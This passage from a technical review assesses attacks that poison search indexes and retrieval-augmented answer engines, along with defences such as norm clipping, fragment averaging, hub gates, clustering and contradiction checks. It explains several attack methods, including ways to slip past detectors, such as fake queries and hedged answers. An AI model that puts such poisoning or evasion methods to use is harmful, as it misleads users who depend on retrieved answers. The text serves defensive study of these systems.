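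On MS MARCO, the best version moved 44.5% of documents from ranks 51 to 100 into the top ten of its main target, a small reranker. For documents at the very bottom of 1,000 candidates, the rate was 22.2%. On another set of queries, from 2019, the rates were 79.5% and 56.9%. Part of the gap may come from the choice of MS MARCO test queries, because the researchers had failed to make sufficiently successful training examples for 125 of the 200. A reranker built from a large language model was harder to manipulate, but 19.0% of the documents from ranks 51 to 100 reached its top ten on MS MARCO.

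The insertions barely changed how well-formed the documents looked. In the larger set of examples from which Bigdeli and colleagues chose their training data, a language model's average rating of linguistic acceptability fell from 0.78 to 0.77 for the middle-ranked documents and stayed at 0.72 for the lowest-ranked ones. Average perplexity rose from 37.3 to 42.4 for the middle-ranked documents and from 51.4 to 67.4 for the lowest-ranked ones, far too little to trigger a lenient filter. Both measures cover the whole document, which is mostly original text, so they could miss a slightly odd sentence.

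CRAFT's training examples had to raise a document's rank without answering the query or repeating it. For the egg question, such text would make a passage look more relevant without making it more useful. This suggests asking a judge whether the document answers the query, rather than whether it is well written. GPT-4o resisted inserted query words, which is encouraging, but those insertions were much cruder than CRAFT's sentences.

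### Whole documents or single passages

As with perplexity, a score for the whole document can hide a short insertion. Suppose a guide to boiling eggs has 20 sentences. Nineteen are useful and score 3 each, while one insults the clinic and scores 0. The average is 2.85, higher than many honest guides would get. If the operator uses the lowest sentence score instead, the document gets 0.

Judging a document by its worst part also produces more false flags. The table shows how many to expect if a check wrongly flags 1% of clean texts, whatever their length, and its errors are independent.

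| What the check scores | Bad sentence's share of the text | Chance of a false flag in a clean document |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 5% | 1.0% |
| Five passages of four sentences | 25% in one passage | 4.9% |
| Twenty separate sentences | 100% of one sentence | 18.2% |

At 18.2%, an operator who withheld every document with a flagged sentence would lose nearly two of every ten clean documents. An answer engine's operator can withhold only the flagged sentences, which would wrongly remove about two of the 200 sentences in those ten documents. This makes the finer check practical, because each mistake removes one sentence rather than a whole document.

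However, single sentences are hard to judge without context. "Do this twice" could belong in the guide or be part of an attack, depending on what comes before it. Passages of a few sentences are therefore a better unit, with some overlap so that a boundary doesn't split an insertion. The judge can also receive the document's title.

Splitting the text is not enough if the operator still asks the judge only about overall relevance. An inserted sentence makes up 25% of a four-sentence passage, close to its share in the MS MARCO experiments, where GPT-4o gave many altered passages a perfect score. The operator could instead ask whether any sentence is unrelated to the rest and, separately, whether any is harmful. The operator would then leave a newsletter invitation out of the answer, and could withhold the whole passage from the language model if it contained a hateful remark.

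A conventional search engine has fewer options, because it can't delete a sentence from someone else's page. Hiding a good 20-sentence guide because of one abusive comment would often do more harm than good, since readers can ignore the comment. The engine could show a different part of the page in its results, and demote the page only if the insertion is dangerous or takes up much of the text.

Checking passages is more worthwhile for an answer engine, because the language model may repeat the inserted sentence or follow an instruction in it. But removing text is also risky. A warning not to take a medicine with alcohol might look unrelated to a question about the dose, and leaving it out could make the answer worse than a stray advertisement would. The operator could keep such warnings by having the judge check the full document before removing anything from a medical text.

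## Detecting documents with unusual embeddings

Most of the checks described so far examine a document's text, but optimising a passage for dense retrieval can also make its embedding unusual. The embedding may have a very large norm, its high score may depend on only a few words, or it may match far more queries than a normal document's embedding does. Testing for one of these traits can, in principle, catch a poisoned document whose text reads normally.

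### Long embeddings and norm clipping

Under the dot product, a long embedding can outrank one whose direction is closer to the query's. As Zhong and colleagues pointed out, no passage's embedding can point in the same direction as many different queries. An attacker who wants to reach all of them therefore gains most by making the embedding long.

If the query's embedding has length 1, a passage's score is the length of its embedding times the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. An injected passage whose embedding has length 3 and cosine 0.3 scores 0.90, so it ranks above a relevant passage with length 1.5 and cosine 0.5, which scores 0.75.

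Zhong and colleagues proposed norm clipping, which shortens every passage embedding above a certain length (or norm) to that length and leaves its direction alone. With a limit of 1.75, the injected passage's score falls to 1.75 × 0.3 = 0.525. The relevant passage is already below the limit, so it keeps its 0.75 and now ranks first. The calculation is

clipped embedding = embedding × min(length, limit) / length

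The formula printed in the 2023 paper appears to have this fraction upside down. As printed, it would multiply the injected passage's embedding by 3/1.75 and raise its score to about 1.54. The results fit only the corrected formula. The table gives these results for Contriever on Natural Questions. Accuracy is the percentage of queries with a correct passage in the top 20 when there is no attack.

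| Length limit | Attack success | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 56.7% |
| 2.25 | 7.2% | 52.4% |
| 2.00 | 3.2% | 52.6% |
| 1.75 | 0.6% | 53.4% |
| 1.50 | 0.2% | 52.2% |
| Close to 0 (same ranking as cosine similarity) | 0.0% | 49.8% |

Even the most lenient limit stops most of the attack. A limit of 1.75 lowers accuracy by 3.3 points, a net loss of about one correct result per 30 queries, whether or not anyone has poisoned the corpus. Accuracy varies little and without a clear pattern across limits from 1.50 to 2.25, so 1.75 may not be the best choice for another corpus.

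### Attacks that keep embeddings short

Zhong and colleagues did not repeat the attack with clipping in place. An attacker who knows the limit gains nothing from making an embedding longer than it, and would work on the embedding's direction instead, as attackers already do with cosine retrievers. That can succeed when the queries share a subject. For example, the attack that promoted an invented phone brand worked on E5, which uses cosine similarity. Zhong and colleagues also warned that attacks on a narrower range of queries might be harder to detect by embedding length.

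Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a filter that discards any passage whose embedding is longer than the longest benign one. It worked well against their original attack on Contriever-ms with ten injected passages per concept. They then added a penalty on embedding length to the attack's optimisation. After filtering, the adapted passages still reached the top ten for 9.6% of queries, compared with about 0% for the simpler baseline attacks. Shortening the embeddings made the attack less successful, but Ben-Tov and Sharif expect that an attacker could improve on this first attempt.

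As with perplexity, one unusual but legitimate passage can determine the threshold of such a filter. Clipping avoids this problem because it doesn't discard any passages, but it changes the ranking for everyone.

Cosine retrievers ignore embedding length, so it is no use to attackers or to defenders trying to detect them. Of the nine retrievers that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested, those using the dot product were more vulnerable. An operator choosing a new retriever can therefore avoid attacks that exploit length by picking one trained for cosine similarity. Switching an existing dot-product model to cosine can reduce accuracy, which fell by 6.9 points for Contriever in the table above.

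### Splitting and masking documents

Other tests change a document slightly and measure how its score changes. If an attacker has made an irrelevant document rank high by adding a few optimised words, removing those words should make the score drop sharply. A relevant document's score should depend less on any one phrase. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) proposes two defences that use this difference.

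RAGPart splits each document into fragments, typically five, and computes an embedding for each fragment. It then averages the embeddings of every combination of three fragments, which gives ten embeddings per document. The search engine runs the query against all ten versions of the corpus and returns the documents that appear most often in the top results. Averaging does little to hinder the retrieval of a relevant document if its fragments have similar embeddings. Contriever's training encourages this similarity because it treats a random part of a document as equivalent to the whole.

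Suppose each fragment of a relevant document has a similarity of 0.5 to the query, so every average is also 0.5. In an injected document, one fragment contains the optimised words and scores 0.9, while the other four score 0.1. Six of the ten three-fragment combinations include the optimised fragment, and they average (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 ≈ 0.37. The other four average 0.1, so the relevant document scores higher in all ten comparisons.

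RAGMask checks only the documents that the retriever has already found. It hides a short run of tokens, recalculates the document's similarity to the query, and repeats this along the whole document. If hiding a run lowers the similarity by at least a set amount, RAGMask permanently removes those tokens. It then reranks the shortened documents. For example, with a threshold of 0.05, it would remove a phrase if hiding it lowered the similarity from 0.80 to 0.50, but keep the phrase if the similarity fell only from 0.70 to 0.68. A relevant document may state its answer in one short phrase, which RAGMask could remove.

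For each of 512 queries, the researchers took three random irrelevant documents and manipulated them in four ways. In the most successful attack on undefended retrievers, a language model rewrote each document to bring its embedding closer to the query's, without simply copying the query. The table shows the results of this attack on Natural Questions, with three percentages in each cell: without a defence, with RAGPart and with RAGMask.

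| Retriever | Queries that find a relevant document | Queries that find a manipulated document |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78 / 54 / 69 | 91 / 6 / 8 |
| ANCE | 55 / 18 / 35 | 79 / 3 / 8 |
| Multilingual E5 | 94 / 76 / 80 | 81 / 7 / 4 |
| GTE-large | 69 / 49 / 59 | 70 / 5 / 7 |

Both defences stop most of the attack, but they also damage ordinary search. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe the loss as minimal, yet with RAGPart, ANCE found a relevant document for only 18% of queries instead of 55%. Few operators would accept that loss to protect against an attack that may never come. For RAGMask, the researchers measured ordinary search with a mask of one token and the attacks with a mask of ten, so the figures don't describe a single configuration.

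RAGMask's performance depends heavily on its threshold. In another test on FiQA, an undefended retriever found a relevant document for 74% of queries and a manipulated document for 95%.

| Threshold and mask length | Relevant document found | Manipulated document found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 10 tokens | 66% | 7% |
| 0.05, 10 tokens | 73% | 28% |
| 0.05, 25 tokens | 71% | 9% |
| 0.10, 25 tokens | 74% | 22% |
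| 0.50, 25 tokens | 74% | 57% |

The third row looks like a good compromise, with a loss of only three points. The last row is hard to explain, because RAGMask should rarely remove anything at a threshold of 0.50, but the success rate was still 38 points lower than without the defence. Some of the benefit may therefore come from something other than the masking.

For RAGPart, the averaging seems to matter more than the voting. A version that averaged all five fragments into one embedding, without a vote, found relevant documents as often as the version with ten combinations (60% of queries on FiQA) and manipulated documents half as often (7% compared with 14%). An operator could get this protection with one embedding per document instead of ten. Splitting documents into 20 fragments reduced the rate for relevant documents to between 21% and 26%.

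### Attacks that spread across the fragments

Pathmanathan and colleagues calculated when RAGPart's vote should hold, assuming that an attacker controls a combination only if it contains at least two manipulated fragments. If two of the five fragments are manipulated, the attacker controls three of the ten combinations, and the vote holds. If three are manipulated, the attacker controls seven, and the vote may fail. An attacker who knows the defence therefore has a reason to change more of the document.

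One of the four attacks scattered its optimised tokens throughout the text, and with RAGPart it succeeded on at most 8% of queries for any retriever. But it optimised the embedding of the whole document, not the embeddings of its fragments or their averages. The language model that rewrote documents had also learned from an undefended retriever. The four attacks were varied and fairly strong, but none was adaptive. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that an attacker would need unusually long fragment embeddings to dominate the average, which an operator could detect. That argument doesn't cover a document whose fragments are all moderately similar to the query, as they would be in an ordinary article on the subject.

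The researchers also acknowledge that neither defence works against a document that says, for example, that Mount Everest is in Spain. The document is about the location of Mount Everest, so it is reasonable for a retriever to return it for a question on that subject. Its score doesn't depend on a few artificial words that a defence could remove.

### Testing whether a score is stable

Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, proposed a test that leaves the documents intact and changes only their ranking. It works as follows:

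1. The retriever finds a set of candidates as usual.
2. For each candidate, ProGRank recalculates the similarity to the query 20 times. Each time, it hides about 10% of the document's tokens at random and switches off random parts of the encoder.
3. In each run, it also calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the similarity would change if certain parameters of the retriever changed slightly. To save time, it uses the parameters of only one small component.
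4. It compares the 20 gradients and lowers the document's score if they disagree.

ProGRank assumes that an optimised document relies on a few fragile features. Some runs happen to disable them and others don't, so the gradients vary. To measure agreement, ProGRank divides the length of the average gradient by the root mean square of the individual lengths. If two runs both give the gradient (1, 0), the result is 1, which means perfect agreement. If they give (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5) and the agreement is 0.71. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the agreement, which is 0 in the first case and 0.35 in the second.

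A second penalty depends on the runs that deviate most from the average. It can reach almost 6, while cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so a relevant document with unstable gradients could fall behind much less relevant ones. ProGRank multiplies both penalties by a weight meant to concentrate them on high-scoring candidates. As printed, however, the formula changes the weight only slightly, from 0.43 for a document 0.3 below the chosen midpoint to 0.57 for one 0.3 above it.

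Yin and colleagues tested ProGRank with three attacks, three retrievers and three language models that wrote the answers. Without a defence, another language model judged that the attacks had succeeded for 76% to 91% of queries on average, depending on the dataset. With ProGRank, the rate was 0% on all three datasets. The test was small, however, with about 80 queries per dataset and 50 clean passages per query. All three attacks also used optimised tokens, which ProGRank is designed to detect. Yin and colleagues don't assume that every injected document is unstable, and their results don't show how well ProGRank would work against one written entirely in plain prose.

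The defence has noticeable drawbacks. It took an average of 4.73 seconds per query from retrieval to answer, compared with 0.90 seconds for GRADA, a rival reranking method that left average attack success at 3% to 8%. Without an attack, the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones fell from 0.440 to 0.304 on HotpotQA. It fell less on MS MARCO and appeared to rise on Natural Questions, though the Natural Questions result varied widely between runs.

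Yin and colleagues also report attacks designed to evade ProGRank, which succeeded for only 1.6% to 3.4% of queries on average. This would be the strongest evidence for any of the three defences, but they do not describe how the attacks worked. They may have optimised the attacks directly for stable gradients, or they may have made little effort to evade the defence. Until someone publishes a detailed account of such an attack, the low rates are weak evidence that ProGRank can withstand an adaptive attack.

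### Hubs

A hub is a document that appears among the top results for an unusually large number of queries. Some hubs arise naturally when embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but an attacker can also create them, as Zhong and colleagues did by designing passages to match many queries.

Hubs may be easier to create in some retrievers than in others. If a model spread its embeddings evenly in all directions, two random texts would have a cosine similarity close to 0. Many models crowd their embeddings into a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated texts get high similarities. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that such models tended to be more vulnerable. For example, E5's embeddings were more crowded than MiniLM's, and E5 was consistently easier to attack. This correlation across a handful of models does not prove that crowding is the cause.

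An operator can look for hubs before adding a document to the index. The operator keeps a fixed sample of queries, called sentinels, and records how similar a document must be to each one to enter its top ten. For every new document, the gate calculates

hub rate = number of sentinels whose top ten the document would enter / number of sentinels

and rejects the document if the rate is too high. Suppose there are 5,000 sentinels and the limit is 1%, or 50 sentinels. A guide to repairing one model of dishwasher might enter the top ten for three of them, so the gate admits it. A passage that enters the top ten for 400 has a hub rate of 8%, and the gate rejects it.

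Pathak and Sharma proposed a gate of this kind before they attacked it in 2026. They set its limit so that it rejected 1% of benign documents. The calculation takes little compute, and it takes no longer as the corpus grows because it compares each new document only with the sentinels. But the gate can catch only documents that match many queries, and an attacker who wants to change one answer doesn't need such a document.

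### Groups of ordinary documents

*Coverage Is Not Containment*, by Pathak and Sharma, tests an attack in which the attacker chooses one query and injects ten documents with embeddings close to it. Each document matches few sentinels, so the gate admits it. In a corpus of 100,000 documents, the injected documents took an average of 9.96 of the top ten places for the target query.

These documents were embeddings without text, but the result also held for real text. The plain-prose documents mentioned earlier, which combine the query's wording with a false claim, all passed the gate and filled all ten places. The attack gets no harder as the corpus grows, because the ten documents compete only with others close to the same query.

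An operator could respond by examining new documents as a group. Pathak and Sharma first tested a check for batches of documents that are too similar to one another, and it caught every attack in which the documents were nearly identical. But documents can all be close to a query without being as close to one another. If ten embeddings each have a cosine of 0.88 with the query and deviate from it in unrelated directions, the cosine between any two of them is only about 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.77. Documents on the same subject in a legitimate upload can be that similar too.

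A second check counts how often the documents in a batch match the same sentinels. With both checks and the gate, the attacker's best result fell from ten places to an average of 4.5. Raising the permitted false-positive rate, even to 10%, made no difference. On a collection of general web text, the attacker still took 7.8 places, and in separate tests with five retrievers the average was between 7.6 and 9.3.

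Checks on batches can also fail when a search engine divides its index among several machines, as large ones often do. If each machine compares only its own new documents, it may receive just one of the attacker's and find nothing suspicious. The attacker could also add the documents slowly or from several accounts. A central record of recent additions would help with the first problem, but the operator would have to keep it for a long time to deal with the second.

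### A limit on checks at indexing

Pathak and Sharma argue that better statistics can't solve this problem. They consider every check that decides from the embeddings of a batch and the sentinels alone, and prove that

true-positive rate ≤ false-positive rate + total variation distance

The total variation distance measures how much attacks and legitimate uploads differ in what a check can detect. It is the largest difference, over all sets of observations, between the probability that an attack produces an observation in the set and the probability that a legitimate upload does. It is 0 if the two have the same distribution of observations and 1 if they never produce the same observation. In the following invented example, a check can detect only how similar the documents in a batch are.

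| Documents in the batch | Attacks | Legitimate uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Very similar | 20% | 10% |
| Fairly similar | 50% | 50% |
| Loosely related | 30% | 40% |

The largest gap is ten percentage points, so the distance is 0.10. A check that flags every batch of very similar documents reaches this limit exactly, catching 20% of attacks and wrongly flagging 10% of legitimate uploads. If the operator accepts a false-positive rate of only 1%, no check can catch more than 11% of attacks. The best achievable result is 2%, from flagging one in ten of the very similar batches at random.

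The proof holds for any attack because it follows almost directly from the definition of the distance, but it doesn't establish how large the distance is in practice. Under the same formula, if the distance were 0.9, a check could catch up to 91% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. The conclusion that checks at indexing must fail therefore depends on experiments.

The preprint's proof covers only checks that use embeddings and sentinels, although its abstract says the attack defeats every filter at indexing. A system that also uses a document's text or the uploader's identity has more information, so the limit doesn't apply to it.

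### How the classifier failed

To estimate the distance, Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on thousands of attacks and legitimate batches. They gave it every feature they could derive from the embeddings and sentinels, including the hub rates and the similarities within each batch. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught only 4.2% of attacks.

That figure depends heavily on which legitimate uploads the classifier had to tell apart from the attacks. It perfectly separated attacks from batches of real documents in their natural positions (AUC 1.00), even when those documents were closely related or covered niche subjects. It failed only when the researchers took groups of real documents on one subject and placed their embeddings in the kind of position that the attack uses. The AUC was then 0.46, about the same as guessing.

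Pathak and Sharma consider this the fair comparison, because a legitimate user could upload niche material that lands in such a position. They may be right, but the usefulness of a detector also depends on how often that happens. Suppose five of every 1,000 legitimate uploads land where attacks do. An operator could send everything in that region to a human reviewer, catching nearly all the attacks and wrongly flagging only 0.5% of legitimate uploads. If 250 of every 1,000 landed there, the same rule would wrongly flag 25%.

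The reported rates suggest the test was closer to the second case. The classifier flagged 3.8% of the matched uploads and 1% of all legitimate ones. If all the false flags fell on matched uploads, about a quarter of the legitimate uploads were matched (1 / 3.8). The perfect separation from real niche subjects suggests that matched uploads are much rarer in practice, at least in the collections tested.

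A classifier's failure also doesn't prove that the distance is small, since a better classifier might find a difference that this one missed. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. It does show that an attacker can pass the gate and partly evade both batch checks. The claim that no embedding check at indexing could do better is plausible for some uploads but unproven for the mix that a real search engine receives.

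### Query demand as a signal

Pathak and Sharma's own detector runs when people search. It looks for queries whose top results consist largely of recently added documents, then counts how many different queries retrieve those documents. After an election, for example, new articles about the winner should appear for many differently worded questions, while an attacker's documents appear for little besides their one target.

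The researchers tested the detector on 300 attacks and 300 legitimate uploads of new material. It caught all the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, and it correctly ignored 714 ordinary queries that had retrieved new legitimate documents. Because it missed none of the 300 attacks, its true detection rate for attacks of exactly this kind is very likely above 99%.

The preprint's central result is the rise from 4.2% to 100%, but the two tests may not be equally hard. The 4.2% comes from a test with legitimate uploads built to resemble attacks. The preprint doesn't say whether the legitimate uploads in the demand test were as hard to distinguish from attacks. A comparably hard test would include legitimate documents that only one query retrieves, such as the manual for an obscure machine.

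The attackers in this test also did nothing to evade the detector. Pathak and Sharma list several ways in which they might:

- They could target popular queries and settle for some of the top places.
- They could spread the documents over several popular queries.
- They could add documents slowly, so that the group no longer counts as recent.
- They could send fake queries to create the appearance of demand.

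The researchers tested none of these, so the 100% result applies only to attackers who don't know about the detector. The last method resembles the false clicks that web spammers already use against engagement signals.

The detector also needs time to measure how many different queries retrieve a group of new documents. Until then, the engine can either show the documents and risk giving some users a poisoned answer, or hold them back and delay legitimate news. Running old queries against the new documents would give an earlier estimate, but search logs contain few queries about an event that has just happened.

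A busy search engine can at least collect the evidence quickly. But in a company's private index, ten new pages about one machine may serve only one engineer asking one question, which is the same pattern the detector treats as an attack.

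## Comparing retrieved documents and weighing their sources

A false document can be readable and on topic, and have an ordinary embedding. For example, a recipe page could advise boiling an egg for 20 minutes to get a soft yolk. To detect the error, a search engine needs information from outside the document, such as the claims in other documents, the document's rank or its source.

### Several documents with the same false answer

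An attacker can corrupt that outside information too. In *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the attacker picks a question and a false answer, for example that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, and injects five short texts that all support it. The attacker can't read the corpus or query the answer engine's language model. In the harder version of the attack, the attacker has no access to the retriever either.

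Each text consists of the question followed by a passage of about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that presents the false answer as fact. The attacker includes the question so that the text ranks high. The attacker also checks that a language model gives the false answer when the passage is its only context, and otherwise asks GPT-4 for another version.

On Natural Questions, the answer engine gave the attacker's answer to 97% of 100 target questions. The rate was 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO. Both parts of the text contributed on Natural Questions, where the attack succeeded in 3% of cases with the question alone and 69% with the false passage alone.

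In this test, the language model received only five texts per question, and on average 4.8 of them were injected, so it had almost no true text to compare them with. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only if the injected texts outnumber those containing the correct answer. But a few injected texts may be enough, because many search results don't contain the answer. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) collected Google results for questions from Natural Questions, and on average only 31% of the results for a question included the correct answer word for word.

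### Clustering similar documents

Texts written to support one false answer tend to resemble one another. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, use this resemblance in a defence with two stages. The first stage compares the retrieved documents:

1. An algorithm called k-means sorts them into two groups by their embeddings.
2. TrustRAG measures how much wording the documents in a group share, and discards a group whose documents are very similar in both embedding and wording.

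In the second stage, the language model checks what is left against its own knowledge:

1. The model writes a passage about the question from memory.
2. It compares this passage with the remaining documents, combines the information that agrees and drops whatever looks malicious or irrelevant.
3. It decides whether to base the final answer on its memory or on the documents.

The wording test uses ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. "The bridge opened to traffic in 1952" and "The old bridge opened in 1952" share five words in order. The score is twice that number divided by the texts' combined length of 13 words, which is 0.77. If the second text is "Engineers completed the crossing during 1952", only "the" and "1952" match, and the score falls to 0.31, although the claim is much the same.

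The table shows how often PoisonedRAG succeeded on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B as the language model, in percent.

| Share of retrieved texts that the attacker injected | No defence | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73 | 50 | 9 |
| 40% | 93 | 2 | 1 |
| 60% | 97 | 3 | 1 |
| 80% | 98 | 19 | 1 |
| 100% | 98 | 6 | 2 |

Clustering does little against a single injected text, because such a text has no near-copies to be grouped with. The defence then relies mostly on the self-check.

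With TrustRAG, the engine answered 83% of the questions correctly even when the attacker had injected all the retrieved texts. Those answers must have come mainly from the model's memory. Llama answered 70% of the questions correctly without documents and 71% with clean ones, so these questions hardly required a search engine. On HotpotQA, Llama's accuracy was 38% without documents but 67% with TrustRAG and only injected texts. That gap is hard to explain, unless asking the model for a whole passage brings out more knowledge than asking it for an answer.

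The self-check is likely to be much weaker for recent events and private files, which the model did not see in training. It could also count against correct documents. If a company has appointed a new chief executive since the model was trained, the model will remember the old name, which conflicts with every correct document.

TrustRAG's first stage, clustering, depends on injected documents being more alike than legitimate ones. Shen and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, because an attacker can vary the texts. Zhou and colleagues tested texts that varied in meaning, logic and style, using a Mistral model. When the attacker had injected at least 40% of the retrieved texts, 5% to 9% of attacks succeeded, compared with 1% to 4% for the original injected texts. But these rates are for both stages combined, so the self-check may have caught texts that the clustering missed. Legitimate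 documents can also be nearly identical, for instance when ten newspapers print the same agency report, and TrustRAG might discard them all.

### A separate answer from each document

RobustRAG, a defence from 2024, has the language model answer the question using one document at a time, so a hidden instruction in one document can corrupt only one of the answers. In the keyword version, the system counts how many answers contain each keyword, drops the keywords that appear in too few and writes the final answer from the rest. Another version averages the probabilities that the separate runs assign to each possible next token.

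Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the engine retrieves ten documents. The true year is 1932, and the injected documents all give 1952.

| Injected documents | Answers of 1932 | Answers of 1952 | No answer | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 1932 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 1952 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | Tie |

The vote removes the false year when the attacker injects three documents, but with eight it removes the true year and makes the false one look well supported. Earlier experiments show that attackers can get this many documents retrieved, since Pathak and Sharma's ten injected documents took every place in the top ten. In the last row, the attacker has injected only three documents, but four of the seven legitimate ones never mention the year. The result therefore depends on how many legitimate documents answer the question.

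RobustRAG has a proof of robustness, but a vote of this kind can guarantee robustness only if the number of injected documents stays below some limit. Zhou and colleagues tested RobustRAG on the questions in the table for TrustRAG. The PoisonedRAG attack succeeded in 27% of cases when a fifth of the retrieved texts were injected, 46% when two fifths were, and 83% when all of them were. The defence was already failing before injected texts formed a majority, perhaps because few of the other texts contained the answer.

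Reducing each document to keywords also discards information. When Shen and colleagues used a small Llama model to write biographies with no attack on the corpus, GPT-4o scored them 56 out of 100 with RobustRAG and 72.6 without a defence. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, RobustRAG took about 12 times as long as an undefended system, while TrustRAG took about twice as long.

### The largest group without contradictions

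ReliabilityRAG, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, also begins with separate answers but uses them only to choose documents:

1. The language model answers the question from each document alone. The system removes documents for which the answer is "I don't know".
2. A second model, trained to recognise contradictions, compares every pair of answers.
3. The system finds the largest group of documents in which no two answers contradict each other. If several groups are equally large, it prefers the one with the higher-ranked documents.
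4. The language model writes the final answer from the full text of the documents in that group.

In the bridge example, the system chooses the majority's answer, as a simple vote would, when three or eight of the ten documents are injected. The two methods differ when three documents support each year. The system then chooses 1932 if the injected documents rank eighth, ninth and tenth, but 1952 if one of them ranks first.

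Shen and colleagues prove that the system selects exactly the legitimate documents if the contradiction model never makes a mistake, all legitimate documents agree, and fewer than half of the documents are injected. With ten relevant results, that allows for up to four injected documents.

The second guarantee tolerates some mistakes by the contradiction model but requires that at most a fifth of the documents be injected. It ensures that the probability of selecting an injected document shrinks exponentially as the number of results grows. For example, 15 results with three injected meet its conditions if the model wrongly finds a contradiction between two legitimate answers less than 2% of the time and misses a contradiction between a legitimate answer and an injected one less than 24% of the time.

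At this size, the guarantee is very weak. The system can fail if too few legitimate documents are consistent with one another. The proof shows that the probability of this is at most e^(−μ(m−1)/6), where m is the number of legitimate documents and μ is a constant, here 0.25. With 12 legitimate documents, the limit is e^(−0.46), or 63%. The proof also assumes that the model's mistakes are independent. An attacker who finds a wording that hides one contradiction could reuse it in every injected document, so the mistakes could easily occur together.

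The simulations are more informative for short lists of results. With a 5% rate of false contradictions and 20% or 40% of real contradictions missed, the system almost never selected an injected document until there were more than about three in a list of ten results, or seven in a list of 20. These simulations also assumed that mistakes were independent.

The next table gives the percentage of questions from Natural Questions that a small Llama model answered correctly using ten retrieved documents. The attacker replaced one document with a false passage, repeated ten times.

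| Method | No attack | False document ranked first | False document ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 58.4 | 47.8 | 42.8 |
| RobustRAG | 51.4 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 60.2 | 56.8 | 60.4 |

ReliabilityRAG did best in all three columns. It increased the median time per query from 0.11 to 0.41 seconds.

Shen and colleagues also designed an attack on the contradiction check. The injected document gives both a correct and an incorrect answer, such as "1932 or 1952", which the contradiction model rarely treats as conflicting with "1932". In a version of ReliabilityRAG for 50 documents, such a document, when ranked first, entered the selected group for 72.4% of queries, compared with 61.4% for an ordinary attack. Accuracy did not fall, because the language model often chose the correct answer.

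### When a high rank is a reason for trust

The version for 50 documents relies more on rank. In each of 20 rounds, it draws two documents at random and generates an answer. It then looks for the largest consistent group of answers. Each document is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one ranked just above it. The first document has about a 10% chance of being drawn each time, while the last has only about a 2% chance of being drawn at all in the 40 draws. On a set of news questions, an attack succeeded in about 22% of cases when the injected document ranked first and 1% when it ranked last. The attack from first place succeeded more often than it did against RobustRAG, which ignores rank.

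Trusting high-ranked documents makes sense if attackers struggle to reach the top ranks. Shen and colleagues argue that this is true of web search, because search engines have fought manipulation for decades. Shen and colleagues did not test this argument, because they placed the injected documents at fixed ranks.

In a private index with a dense retriever, rank measures little more than similarity to the query, which attackers optimise when they poison a corpus. Ben-Tov and Sharif's injected passages always ranked first when the attacker knew the exact query. Giving extra weight to the first result would help such an attacker. For company files, Shen and colleagues suggest other signals, such as the author's seniority or the date of the last update.

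Most of the retrieved documents can also be wrong without an attack. On the day a museum changes its opening hours, one page may have the new times and nine the old ones. When a question has several defensible answers, ReliabilityRAG would favour the view in the highest-ranked documents. Shen and colleagues suggest that a future version could instead present each view or ask the user to clarify the question.

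### One passage against true evidence

An attacker doesn't always need to control most of the retrieved documents when the language model processes them all together. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attacks fact-checking systems, which retrieve evidence and judge whether it supports or refutes a claim. The attacker collects evidence that the system is likely to find. A language model then writes a passage to counter that evidence, tests it on a substitute fact-checker and revises it if the verdict doesn't change.

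With ten retrieved passages and Llama 3.3 70B as the fact-checker, one injected passage per claim reversed 43% to 58% of the verdicts, depending on the dataset. Five injected passages reversed 73% to 85%. The model evidently does not decide by counting the passages on each side, and one passage that responds to the opposing evidence can outweigh several that don't. Generating a separate answer from each passage should reduce this advantage by limiting each passage to one vote. But Wu and colleagues report that ADMIT still had high success rates against several defences, including one in which a language model consolidates the evidence.

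ADMIT also shows a weakness of filters based on word overlap with the query. PoisonedRAG's texts begin with the exact question, so simple text matching can catch them, as Wu and colleagues point out. ADMIT avoids this by putting rephrased search queries in front of its passages, and the reversed verdicts show that the retriever still found many of them. An operator could flag looser matches too, but this could also catch legitimate help pages and forum threads, many of which have the user's question as their title.

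TrustRAG's wording test compares documents with one another, so it doesn't depend on the query, which avoids one problem with word overlap. When Zhou and colleagues removed the question from PoisonedRAG's texts, the attack succeeded in 1% to 11% of cases with both stages of TrustRAG in place. However, an attacker can still word each injected text differently.

### Thirteen words on one web page

A planted recommendation may not contradict any other retrieved page. If one page praises an invented restaurant and nine others each praise a different real one, the recommendations don't contradict one another, so a contradiction check may accept the invented restaurant. If the check instead treats every different recommendation as a contradiction, the legitimate pages also conflict with one another, and no restaurant has a majority.

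Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech tested recommendations of this kind in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026). Deep-research agents are AI systems that run many web searches for one question and write a long report with citations. The researchers gave three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software and how to cancel a subscription. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from platforms with user-generated content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The same pages often came up for differently worded questions, so an attacker could affect many reports by altering one page.

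For each topic and agent, the researchers chose the user-generated page that came up most often. They added about 13 words promoting an invented product, service or business to the snippet of that page that the search engine returned to the agent, and changed nothing on the live web. The table gives the results in percent.

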